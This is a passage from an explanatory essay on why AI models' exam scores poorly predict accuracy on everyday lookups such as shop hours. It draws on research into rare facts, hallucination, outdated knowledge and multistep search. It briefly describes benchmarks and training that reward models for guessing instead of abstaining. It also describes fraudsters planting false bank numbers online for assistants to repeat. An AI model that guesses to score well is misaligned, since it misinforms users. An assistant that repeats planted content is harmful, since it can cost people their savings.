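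Trained users with a newer model benefited more than the participants in the Oxford trial. In a randomised study that Wu and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark, 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases. Their plans were better when they could consult GPT-5.4, but still worse than those of the strongest models working alone, largely because the doctors left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Both the users and the model were different from those in the Oxford trial, so the two results don't conflict, and we can't tell which difference mattered more.

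Some failures can't be blamed on inexperienced users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study that gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, prepared descriptions of patients. The product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

### Basic legal questions in 2024

Law has less evidence of this kind, and the best-known study is now dated. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) describes how researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 more than 200,000 questions each about American court cases, which the models answered without searching. The questions ranged from simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion, to legal reasoning, such as whether two cases conflict.

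On specific legal questions, the models gave false answers 69% to 88% of the time. They did worse on harder tasks, and most did no better than guessing when asked how one case bears on another. They did worse on questions about local courts than on questions about the Supreme Court, even though both are equally simple to ask. When a question contained a false assumption, such as asking why a judge dissented when that judge had agreed with the majority, GPT-3.5 often accepted the assumption.

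GPT-4, the model that passed the bar exam, wasn't one of the three models in this study, so the study can't prove that models which pass the exam can't handle basic legal facts, though people sometimes cite it as proof. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at around the bottom 10% of candidates, so it did poorly on both the exam and legal lookups, as we would expect from the second premise. The study is better evidence that a model's accuracy can vary widely within one subject, depending on how well known the case is. Its error rates don't apply to current models, or to legal research tools that search.

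### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested the same models on both a licensing exam and questions about local shops. Empirank's audit checked facts about local businesses, but it covered only one OpenAI configuration, so it could not compare models. The claim that exam scores poorly predict accuracy on everyday lookups is therefore an inference from related evidence, most of it medical.

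The evidence is fairly strong that exam scores are a poor guide to how often a model gets everyday questions wrong. Models with almost identical, almost perfect scores on guideline questions performed very differently when they had to work from a laboratory report, a task much closer to a medical exam than a question about a bakery's holiday hours is. The evidence is weaker that exam scores are a poor guide to how models rank on everyday questions. A study that covered everything from small, old models to the newest ones would probably find that those with better exam scores also did better on opening hours, because scores on almost any two benchmarks are somewhat correlated.

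It might also show that the best models get nearly all the opening hours right, as with the bus times in the invented table. The medical evidence doesn't rule that out. A current model can easily read "closes at three" from an up-to-date listing, so its error rate may depend mostly on whether it has one.

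## Rare facts and facts that change

Without a current listing for the bakery, a model can answer only from its training. The third premise is that the model already contains the facts people ask about, or that the system can fetch them. Whether a model has learned a fact depends mainly on how often the training data repeats it, and the fact may have changed since training.

### How a model stores a fact

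Each time a fact comes up in training, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce it. This gain fades as training moves on to other text, according to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). A rule of contract law found in thousands of documents comes up again before the last gain has faded, so the gains add up. The hours of the bakery on Mill Street are a long-tail fact, one that appears in very few documents, and the model may retain almost nothing from a couple of mentions.

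*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives an idea of how often a model needs to see a fact to learn it. The researchers added invented facts to the training data of small models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Larger models can learn from fewer exposures. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that the point in training when a fact first appears also matters.

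Lack of space is probably not the main obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. If a shop's name, address and hours took 1,000 bits, ten million shops would need about five billion parameters, a small fraction of the total in the largest models. But a model reaches this capacity only for facts that appear many times in its training data, and hardly any shop is mentioned that often.

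### Accuracy on rare facts in 2022 and 2023

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

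Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on those questions. The team also retrained a smaller model after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions from its training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the original model couldn't answer them either. So repetition seems to improve recall. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the documents the team checked contained enough information to answer the question.

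*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of their subjects by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%.

GPT-4, which passed the bar exam, also did poorly on simple factual questions. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked it about films, books, researchers and general subjects, and let it answer "unsure". It got 40.3% right for the most popular subjects, 33.4% for the middle group and 19.0% for the least popular. It abstained on about half of all the questions and answered about 20% wrongly.

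Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results to estimate how large a model must be to match people on questions about rare facts. They give a quadrillion parameters in the introduction and a quintillion in a later section, so the estimate was rough even then.

### What larger models changed

Models now do much better on rare facts at far smaller sizes than that. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested them on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts for which sources give differing accounts. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to all but 2.19% to 2.65% of the questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions with no verified answer fell from 81% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% for the one with 397 billion. Giving every verified answer was much harder, and the best open model did so for only 52% of questions.

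*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the sixth tier, but the best models reached only 22% to 28% on the seventh. The seventh-tier scores are low partly by design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them.

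Developers have become very good at making small models reason well, so a small model today can match a much larger one from a few years ago on many tests. If accuracy on rare facts had improved in the same way, it would have risen by about 15 points a year among models of the same size. Li found no clear rise across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Better reasoning doesn't let a model work out a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened.

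A model can therefore score higher than another on a professional exam while knowing fewer rare facts. Qwen 3.5 9B scored higher than GPT-4 on MedQA. On Li's questions, GPT-4 scored 68.6%, while the trend line predicts about 39% for a model with 9 billion parameters. That figure is not a test result for Qwen 3.5 9B, but several small Qwen models in the study scored below the line. Someone choosing between the two models by exam score would probably pick the one that knows far fewer rare facts.

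Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 of the models, they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers estimated α, β and γ from the data. The two variables accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. Near the middle of the curve, quality was about 0.22 higher for a model ten times larger in three of the four model families, and about 0.08 higher for a topic with ten times the literature. By that estimate, a tenfold larger model roughly makes up for a topic having a thousandth of the literature. But S counts works on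 a topic, not how often the training data repeats any one reference, and the models could choose the best-known works to list.

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When the researchers asked ordinary questions, these models couldn't reliably answer for 26% to 34% of the facts, or 11% to 12% if they could reason first.

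Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. The models also had trouble when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia mentioned two things. They could still pick the right answer from a list, so a multiple-choice exam would not reveal that weakness.

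These results show that the largest models now know many facts that few people look up. But even the subject of a rarely visited Wikipedia page has usually had more written about it than a bakery has, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change.

### What facts seen only once imply

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model must get some rare facts wrong, even if its training data contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The reasoning goes like this:

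1. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule or other fact reveals them. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, while the sum of two numbers is not.
2. The training data leaves some of these facts out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often the next question will concern a missing fact. The estimate is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen most species only once should expect to meet new ones.
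3. The model is calibrated, so the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards this. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen.
4. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that remaining probability therefore goes to false statements.

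The 2025 version gives a minimum error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of the N training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose the training data contains 100,000 statements of shop hours, of which 40,000 concern shops that appear only once and 60,000 repeat the hours of better-known shops. Then s is 0.40, and a calibrated model that always answers will get roughly 40% of questions wrong, if people ask about shops in the same proportions as the data mentions them. The model may have memorised the hours of all 40,000 shops and still make these errors, because when 40% of the statements concern shops that appear only once, about 40% of questions will probably concern shops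 it has never seen.

The guaranteed minimum is much lower than 40%. With 1,000 possible wrong timetables per shop and perfect calibration, the terms for wrong answers and chance subtract about 33 percentage points, which leaves 7%. With ten million statements and the same share of single mentions, the minimum would be about 36%.

Real shops don't fully meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. It assumes every possible answer is equally likely to be right, but many shops close at five or six, so a guess about an unknown shop will often be correct. The proof also assumes independent samples, accurate data and, in the original version, a world that doesn't change. Outdated or mistaken listings would add errors.

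The result still helps explain why an exam question differs from a question about a bakery. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they appear repeatedly in training, although it may do so for other reasons. Most of what licensing exams test appears repeatedly in training, but the hours of small shops often don't.

An assistant can still avoid inventing opening hours. The bound applies to a model before its developer trains it to be an assistant, and "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. A model that abstained whenever it couldn't recall a shop's hours would make no mistakes of this kind, though it would no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof requires. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports this, reporting that models made fewer false statements when researchers deliberately made them favour facts they had learned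 well. In practice, models often guess, partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

Retrieval is another way to avoid the problem. If the system fetches the bakery's timetable, the model can read the hours without having seen them before. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still has to abstain or guess.

### When the answer changes

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. A closed-book answer can't take account of anything later, except by luck. The reported cutoff can also mislead. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source often matches a version from a date very different from the reported cutoff. Researchers can also estimate a cutoff by asking a model about events in chronological order. When *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested Grok-4 this way, the model answered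 accurately about events up to late 2024. For later events, its accuracy dropped and it declined to answer far more often.

How much the cutoff matters depends on the fact. For a test called FreshQA, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, divided questions with valid premises into three groups:

- The answer almost never changes, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
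- The answer changes over several years, such as how many models of car Tesla sells.
- The answer changes within a year or less, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.

A bakery's hours don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they may stay the same for five years and then change without notice. FreshQA also leaves out anything likely to change more than once a week. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out that such tests usually label answers as current or outdated but don't model how quickly they go out of date.

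If one shop in five changes its hours each year, a model that perfectly reproduced every shop's hours from two years ago would now be wrong about 36% of them, assuming the changes are independent and no shop goes back to its old hours. A larger model trained on the same data would do no better, because the data would be just as out of date.

In April 2023, GPT-4 without search correctly answered at most 15% of the FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly. It declined to answer 60% of them, and declining is often the best a model without search can do. Larger models did not reliably do better on these questions.

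Scores have risen a lot since then. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without search, scored 74.3% on the latest version of FreshQA but only 20.5% on LiveNewsBench's own questions, which come from recent news. According to *OKBench* (2025), FreshQA has a fixed set of about 600 questions whose answers people update by hand. A newer model may therefore have learned many of the current answers in training. An old answer can also become right again. Vu and colleagues note that a model trained in 2021 could correctly name *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama in 2023, because it had also won in 2020. A high score on an older test of current knowledge can therefore be weak evidence that a model knows recent facts. We can't infer from the 20.5% how often Gemini would get shop hours wrong, because the news questions are more complex.

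Exam content also goes out of date. When a legislature amends a statute or doctors revise a treatment guideline, the training data still contains textbooks that teach the old version. A public test may also keep its old answer key, so a model could lose a mark for recommending the current treatment. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines this problem in tests of factual knowledge. Its definition of a time-sensitive question excludes questions that depend on personal or local context, arguably including the one about the bakery. An exam can still be useful with a few outdated questions, but someone asking about Thursday's opening hours needs a current answer.

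### A famous museum

Thousands of guidebooks and travel articles list a famous museum's hours, so a large model should recall them well. But if the museum starts closing on Tuesdays after the model's training cutoff, the model will still give the old hours.

A model's answer may be wrong even if the fact changed before the training cutoff. Suppose 5,000 documents in the training data give the old opening hours and 50 give the new ones. A model trained to predict that text will tend to favour the old hours. Repetition helps a model learn contract law, but it also makes an outdated fact harder to replace.

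The nearest evidence comes from tests of other facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which presents a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an earlier benchmark called evolveQA. In that test, models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. They had apparently learned the new fact but recalled the old one more easily. We expect the same with museum hours, though evolveQA doesn't show how often it would happen.

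A mistake about the museum would also be harder to spot than one about the bakery. A model that was not trained on the bakery's hours may give a different answer each time someone asks, but it would probably repeat the museum's old hours consistently. Those hours would also match a guidebook from the same period, if a visitor checked one. To answer correctly, the assistant would need to find the museum's current timetable.

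## How searching for an answer goes wrong

An assistant has to search to find a museum's current timetable or a bakery's hours this Thursday. Searching gives it access to information from after its training cutoff, but replaces one act of recall with several steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

### Seven steps to Thursday's hours

"Is the bakery on Mill Street open this Thursday?" takes roughly seven steps to answer.

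1. Decide to search. The typical error is to answer from memory, which is most likely when the model has learned a place's old hours well.
2. Identify the business. A shop with the same name in another town, or another branch, takes the bakery's place, as when Google's AI confused CBC's Ontario bakery with one in Illinois.
3. Find a current source. The assistant uses an old directory page, or last year's holiday notice.
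4. Settle conflicts between sources. The website gives three o'clock and the map listing gives five, and the assistant takes whichever it found first.
5. Read the hours. It takes Saturday's line for Thursday's, or the café's hours for the shop's.
6. Apply them to the date. This Thursday is a public holiday, and the assistant gives the ordinary Thursday hours.
7. Answer and cite. The answer contradicts what the assistant found, or the link leads to a page that doesn't support it.

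A licensing exam mostly tests steps 5 and 6, because the question already supplies the facts.

Nobody has good figures for how often each of the other steps fails, but there are two rough estimates for step 2. LLM Listed's press release *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) gives its estimate in the title, but it also launches a service that protects companies from such errors. Empirank's audit confirmed 181 of 182 identities, which suggests a much lower error rate. However, Empirank had dropped nine other recommendations as unidentifiable. If those nine and the one unconfirmed identity were all mix-ups, the rate would be 10 in 191, or about one in 20.

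### How small losses add up

Suppose an assistant rightly decides to search 98% of the time. It then picks the right bakery 95% of the time, ends up with the current hours 95% of the time, and reads them and applies them to Thursday correctly 99% of the time. These figures are invented, and the last two each combine two of the steps above. The chance that everything goes right is:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.88

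No figure is below 95%, yet something goes wrong for about one question in eight.

A model that does better on exams would mostly improve the last figure, which is already the highest. Raising that figure to 100% increases the total from 87.6% to 88.4%. Raising the chance of picking the right bakery from 95% to 99% instead increases the total to 91.2%.

Multiplying the figures is exact if each one describes how often a step works when all the earlier steps have worked. If a tester instead measures each step separately, over all questions, the product is right only if the steps fail independently. They probably don't. A bakery without a website is harder to identify, and its current hours are harder to find, so failures tend to fall on the same questions. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 95% of questions go smoothly, compared with 87% if they never overlap (100 − 2 − 5 − 5 − 1).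 When errors are this rare, dependence between the steps can raise the average well above the product but can hardly lower it. When failures do cluster, though, questions about the same few businesses are answered wrongly again and again.

A failed step doesn't always make the answer wrong. An assistant that looks up the wrong bakery will often still be right that the one the user asked about is open on an ordinary Thursday, because most bakeries are. It can also recover from a mistake, for instance by noticing that the address it found is in the wrong state.

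### Nine models in a simulated city

These failures are hard to measure in the real world because the tester has to know the facts about every shop when the question is asked. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a world from real map data. The simulation has 1,376 places in six cities and a clock that moves forward during a task, so restaurants can close and roads can jam on schedule. Models use 31 tools to search for places, check hours, plan routes and read local notices.

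The team gave nine models 1,237 tasks. In the basic ones, a model has to identify a place from clues, find a place that meets several conditions, or plan a journey. In one task, the user wants a quiet vegetarian café that takes reservations, within ten minutes' walk of Oxford Street. The best result on any of the three kinds was 38.0% (65 of 171 tasks), from Gemini 3.7 Flash on finding places. On itineraries lasting several days, no model got above 8.7%.

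The models did somewhat better, up to 43.8%, at arranging a meeting for several people, although this sounds harder than finding a café. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues describe, the request lists the candidate venues, so the task looks more like an exam question.

AI models sorted the failures by main cause, and people screened the results. When conditions stayed fixed, about 82% of failures came from trouble with finding, checking or combining evidence. Misread images and poor spatial reasoning accounted for far fewer. Some of the individual cases closely resemble the bakery problem:

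- Claude Opus 5 had to identify a London hotel from a street-view picture. It found the right hotel, which adjoins St Pancras station, and then answered with the station because the station was the more prominent landmark.
- A DeepSeek model had to find a business in Singapore's Raffles Place district whose listed prices include tax. It chose a clinic whose prices do include tax, but the branch is in Tanjong Pagar.
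- Qwen3.8-Max ruled out a Cape Town restaurant that was open late because police had closed a block in the same district. The closure reached 500 metres from its centre, and the restaurant was about 866 metres away.

The last of these is close to a false closure. The model had read a genuine notice but applied it to a business that the closure didn't affect.

In the case closest to reading opening hours, a user wanted a three-day London itinerary that included a department store with a café on the Tuesday. The store had to open by nine, even if the visit came later. Claude Opus 5 looked up Selfridges' hours twice and found both times that it opened at ten. It still included Selfridges in the itinerary, although its final explanation correctly gave the opening time as ten.

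The model had found the right store and read its hours correctly, so it failed only at applying them. Any current model would probably reject Selfridges if a short question gave both the opening time and the nine o'clock condition. In this run, the hours first came up at step 31 of 77, among facts about many other places.

### When conditions change during the task

Zhou and colleagues also ran 149 of the tasks in a version where something relevant changed while the model was working. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated events were happening as well. The models made most of their queries early and rarely checked again. In one run, Claude Opus 5 looked up a restaurant at 11:14. The restaurant closed for a private function at 11:22, but the model moved the clock forward to 12:30 and recommended it without checking again.

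To separate finding a change from dealing with it, the team gave three models every relevant update. These models averaged 21.9% under fixed conditions, 16.3% when given the updates, and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. Having to act on the changes therefore lowered the average by about six percentage points, and having to find them lowered it by about nine more.

Models often made the wrong decision even after finding the right text. Among runs in which a model had seen every relevant change, only 43.1% ended in a correct decision. In another 36.4%, the model reported the changes correctly but decided wrongly. For example, Claude Opus 5 worked out that a traffic jam had lengthened a trip to 62 minutes and wrote that this exceeded the user's 56-minute limit, but it still marked the trip as feasible in the field for its final decision.

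When an assistant answers a question about the bakery in ten seconds, the answer is unlikely to change during the search. But if the assistant checks on Monday for a visit on Thursday, the answer can be out of date by then because the baker posted a notice on Wednesday.

A task succeeds only if the model gets every required part right, so none of these percentages is an error rate for a plain question about opening hours. If finding a café took ten independent steps, a model that got each step right 91% of the time would complete the task only about 39% of the time.

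The marking is also stricter than a user would be. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right venue for a meeting in Cape Town and gave good reasons, but it failed because it had entered the venue's coordinates as zero, zero. In another task, the user insisted on gluten-free food, but the accepted answer was a hotel whose record didn't mention it. Some answers that would have served the user well can therefore be marked wrong, though these examples don't show how many.

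### Linked searches in Chinese cities

*LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability on data from a large Chinese platform for restaurants, hotels and other local services. Its database holds about 1.35 million business entries from nine cities. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 35.6% of the 900 tasks right.

This figure can't be used as an error rate for questions about opening hours either. He and colleagues graded users' questions by difficulty and excluded the two easiest levels, which include simple factual questions. Every task they kept requires several linked searches, for example to compare businesses and then plan a schedule around the chosen one. Most of the models they tested are also from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

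The benchmark is more useful for showing how errors in the chain affect one another. Three experts examined 580 failed runs by the best model and blamed 38.6% of them on how it used its search tools, such as searching too little or repeating itself. In 30.9%, the model had no plan for the order of its searches. A failed search then affected later steps because the model didn't check its results or go back.

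In another 11.7% of cases, the model wrote a long query that left out or buried an essential condition. For the bakery, that would be like searching for "best bakeries with fresh bread and friendly service" without mentioning Mill Street. In the remaining 18.8%, the search results were so long that the relevant information got lost in them.

Searching more helped only up to a point. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 30.6% of tasks right when it could search for up to two rounds, 35.6% with five and 32.4% with eight. Its score for basing claims on the evidence it retrieved fell each time the limit rose, from 54.7% with two rounds to 37.4% with eight. An AI model gave these scores, so the exact values are uncertain, but a steady fall of 17 points is a reason to doubt that more searching automatically makes an answer better grounded.

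### When the source is wrong

In both benchmarks, a correct record exists for the model to find, but real shops don't always have one. RecoRadar's *Thanksgiving hours* (2026), a software vendor's guide for marketing agencies, relays a complaint from a business with eight locations. Google and Bing had the right holiday hours for one of its stores last December, but Apple Maps didn't, and a customer arrived to find the store closed. An assistant that relied on the Apple listing could have made no mistakes after that and still sent the customer to a closed store.

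Errors like this are easy to make because the same fact appears in several places. A baker who closes for a holiday may have to update the shop's website and its Google, Apple and Bing listings. Similarly, if a doctor moves or stops taking new patients, the old directory entry stays until someone corrects it.

When websites list different hours for a bakery, an assistant can't tell which are right by counting sources, because directories copy from one another. Ten pages may repeat one old listing while only the bakery's own page has the new hours. The date on a page helps, but it may show when the layout last changed rather than when anyone last checked the hours.

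Sometimes sources conflict and even a careful reader would struggle to choose between them. Zhou and colleagues describe a simulated task in which Grok 4.5 had to book a table for eight. The restaurant's record gave a maximum of seven, but the booking tool confirmed the booking. The model noticed the conflict, checked the record again and went with the confirmation. This choice was marked wrong, though many people would also have trusted a confirmed booking.

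Some wrong information online is deliberate. A fraudster can publish a false customer-service number next to a bank's name on several websites, hoping an assistant will repeat it. Finding the same number on a second page is no protection, since the fraudster may have written that page too. The bank's own website or the back of the customer's card is a safer source. This kind of error can do far more harm than a wrong closing time, because someone who calls a false bank number can lose their savings.

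### Research tools for lawyers

Tests of finished products are closer to ordinary use than simulated cities are. In law, companies sell assistants that search large legal databases before they answer. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes a 2024 test of three of these assistants on more than 200 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34% of the time.

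The researchers counted two kinds of failure. An answer could be wrong about the law or the facts, or it could be misgrounded, meaning it described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support the claim. A lawyer who trusts a misgrounded answer may cite an irrelevant case to a judge.

Many of the errors have close equivalents in a search for the bakery on Mill Street. A precedent from the wrong jurisdiction, like a listing for the wrong bakery, may use all the right words and still not apply. A precedent that a later court has overturned is like last year's opening hours. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it. A false assumption in the user's question can also mislead a tool. One tool agreed with a false suggestion that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised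 same-sex marriage, and invented a reason for the dissent, but the tools generally handled false assumptions well.

The researchers designed their questions to be challenging, so the error rates are probably higher than in routine use. Retrieval did help, as the tools made fewer errors than general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but they fell well short of the "hallucination-free" citations that some providers had promised.

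Results from the following year look better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on about 200 research questions from law firms. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered citations and clarity, the four products got 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

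This doesn't show that the tools from 2024 had improved, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication, which may have removed some poor results. Graders could award partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The comparison with lawyers still matters because legal research is hard for people too, and an imperfect system may make fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the work. That defence is harder to make for opening hours, since a person who phones the bakery will nearly always get them right.

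Vals AI also found that when ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it often reported this and then answered from its own knowledge. That sometimes earned marks on legal questions, but it would be little help with a question about a bakery's opening hours.

### Answers about the news

The right answer to a news question, like a shop's opening hours, can change overnight. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers given by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

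Gemini pushed up the sourcing figure because it had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%. In one case, Gemini linked a claim about a French radio programme to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from the same year, compares eight AI search engines and finds all of them bad at citing news.

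The results for individual questions, which exclude sourcing problems, are the most relevant to everyday lookups. Significant problems appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Both questions ask for a single number, but the number of hosts was settled, while the death toll kept changing as reports came in. Two questions can't establish a rule, and the death toll was probably harder in other ways too, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if changing facts are harder to look up than stable ones.

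An AI assistant can get even a short, widely reported fact wrong. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. Any news site would have had the right answer, so the failure probably came at step 1 or step 3.

The overall figure of 45% is a poor guide to how well chatbots answer simple questions, such as when a bakery opens. Journalists marked answers down for missing context and for mixing opinion with fact, which hardly matter for such questions. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes later audits in which chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement. The questions in the broadcasters' study also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.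 Few people ask for news that way, and the instruction may have caused more sourcing errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, which the BBC had run, to 37% in this one.

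### Removing steps from the chain

A good service may not need to search the web. If someone taps the bakery on a map and asks about Thursday, the tap identifies the bakery, and the app can fetch the hours from a single record. In the invented example, this removes the first two figures and leaves 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If the baker also keeps the record right 99% of the time, the result rises to about 0.98. The error rate falls from 12% to 2% without any change in the model.

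The best evidence on databases comes from He and colleagues, who tested three models with and without access to their database of businesses. The figures are the share of tasks each model got right.

| Model | No tools | Business database | Database and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.3% | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.9% | 23.9% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.8% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

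The database roughly tripled the number of right answers, and web search added about nine points. Some tasks depended on weather, news or events, which a business database doesn't cover. The researchers didn't test web search alone, so the results don't show that a database is better than the open web.

Many of the correct answers also came from the same database, so its records could hardly be wrong by the test's standard. The gain shows what a model can do with near-perfect records. A real database would help less if shopkeepers forgot to update it.

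The evidence from the legal products is more mixed. In the Vals AI test, products with their own databases were no more accurate on average than ChatGPT with the open web. They scored six points higher for citation quality, except on questions that needed the most recent information, where ChatGPT's citations were better. A closed database excludes unreliable pages, but it can also lack recent news.

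A good record also helps only if the assistant uses it. The Ohio bookshop's owner had claimed the shop's Google listing, yet the AI summary above it described the shop as permanently closed. A deployer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the hours from the record into the answer, instead of having the model restate them.

Simple lookups can work well even without such measures. RecoRadar reports that five out of five AI answers gave a Kansas City museum's correct hours for Veterans Day. That is encouraging, but five answers about one museum is a very small sample. Even if only 55% of such answers were right, five independent answers would all be right about one time in 20.

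The assistant's other way to shorten the chain is to call the shop. According to RecoRadar, Google announced in November 2026 that its Ask Maps feature could call local businesses to find appointments for services such as pet care and car repairs, starting in the United States. It also announced that Gemini could place calls for users, including calls to several shops at once. The person who answers may know about Thursday's closure before any website mentions it, so the assistant no longer has to find a current page or choose between conflicting ones.

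It is harder to estimate how much calling improves accuracy, because several steps can still go wrong. The assistant can still find a different bakery's number or a planted one. It also has to ask the question clearly and understand the reply, and the person who answers has to know the holiday hours. If nobody picks up, the shop may be closed or the staff may be busy.

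## Guesses and inconsistent answers

If nobody at the bakery picks up the phone, the assistant can say it doesn't know whether the shop is open, or it can guess. Most bakeries open on most Thursdays, so an assistant that always guessed "yes" would have high average accuracy. But the person reading the answer can't tell whether the assistant checked. An average doesn't show how many wrong answers were guesses the model could have held back, or whether the model would answer the same way if asked again. This weakens the fourth premise, that high average accuracy makes a single answer dependable.

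### Why a blank never pays

On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam and on the USMLE, a wrong answer is scored the same as a blank. A candidate who knows 900 of 1,000 answers and guesses the rest, with four options each, gets about 25 more right and 75 wrong. This is acceptable in an exam because nobody acts on a candidate's wrong answers, but an assistant that guessed the same way when answering one question each from 1,000 people would misinform about 75 of them.

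Kalai and colleagues argue that developers test models in much the same way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

They argue that if an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release, so they tend to end up with models that guess. This adds to the errors that models make because their training data mentions some facts only once.

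Training can also reward guessing directly. Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it practice questions and rewarding correct answers. The MIT paper *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewards based only on correctness often make models give more false answers in other subjects.

Search reduces the number of guesses, but a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing. If a model is asked a yes-or-no question about the bakery on Mill Street and its search finds nothing useful, "yes" might earn a point, while "I couldn't find out" earns none.

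### What a wrong answer should cost
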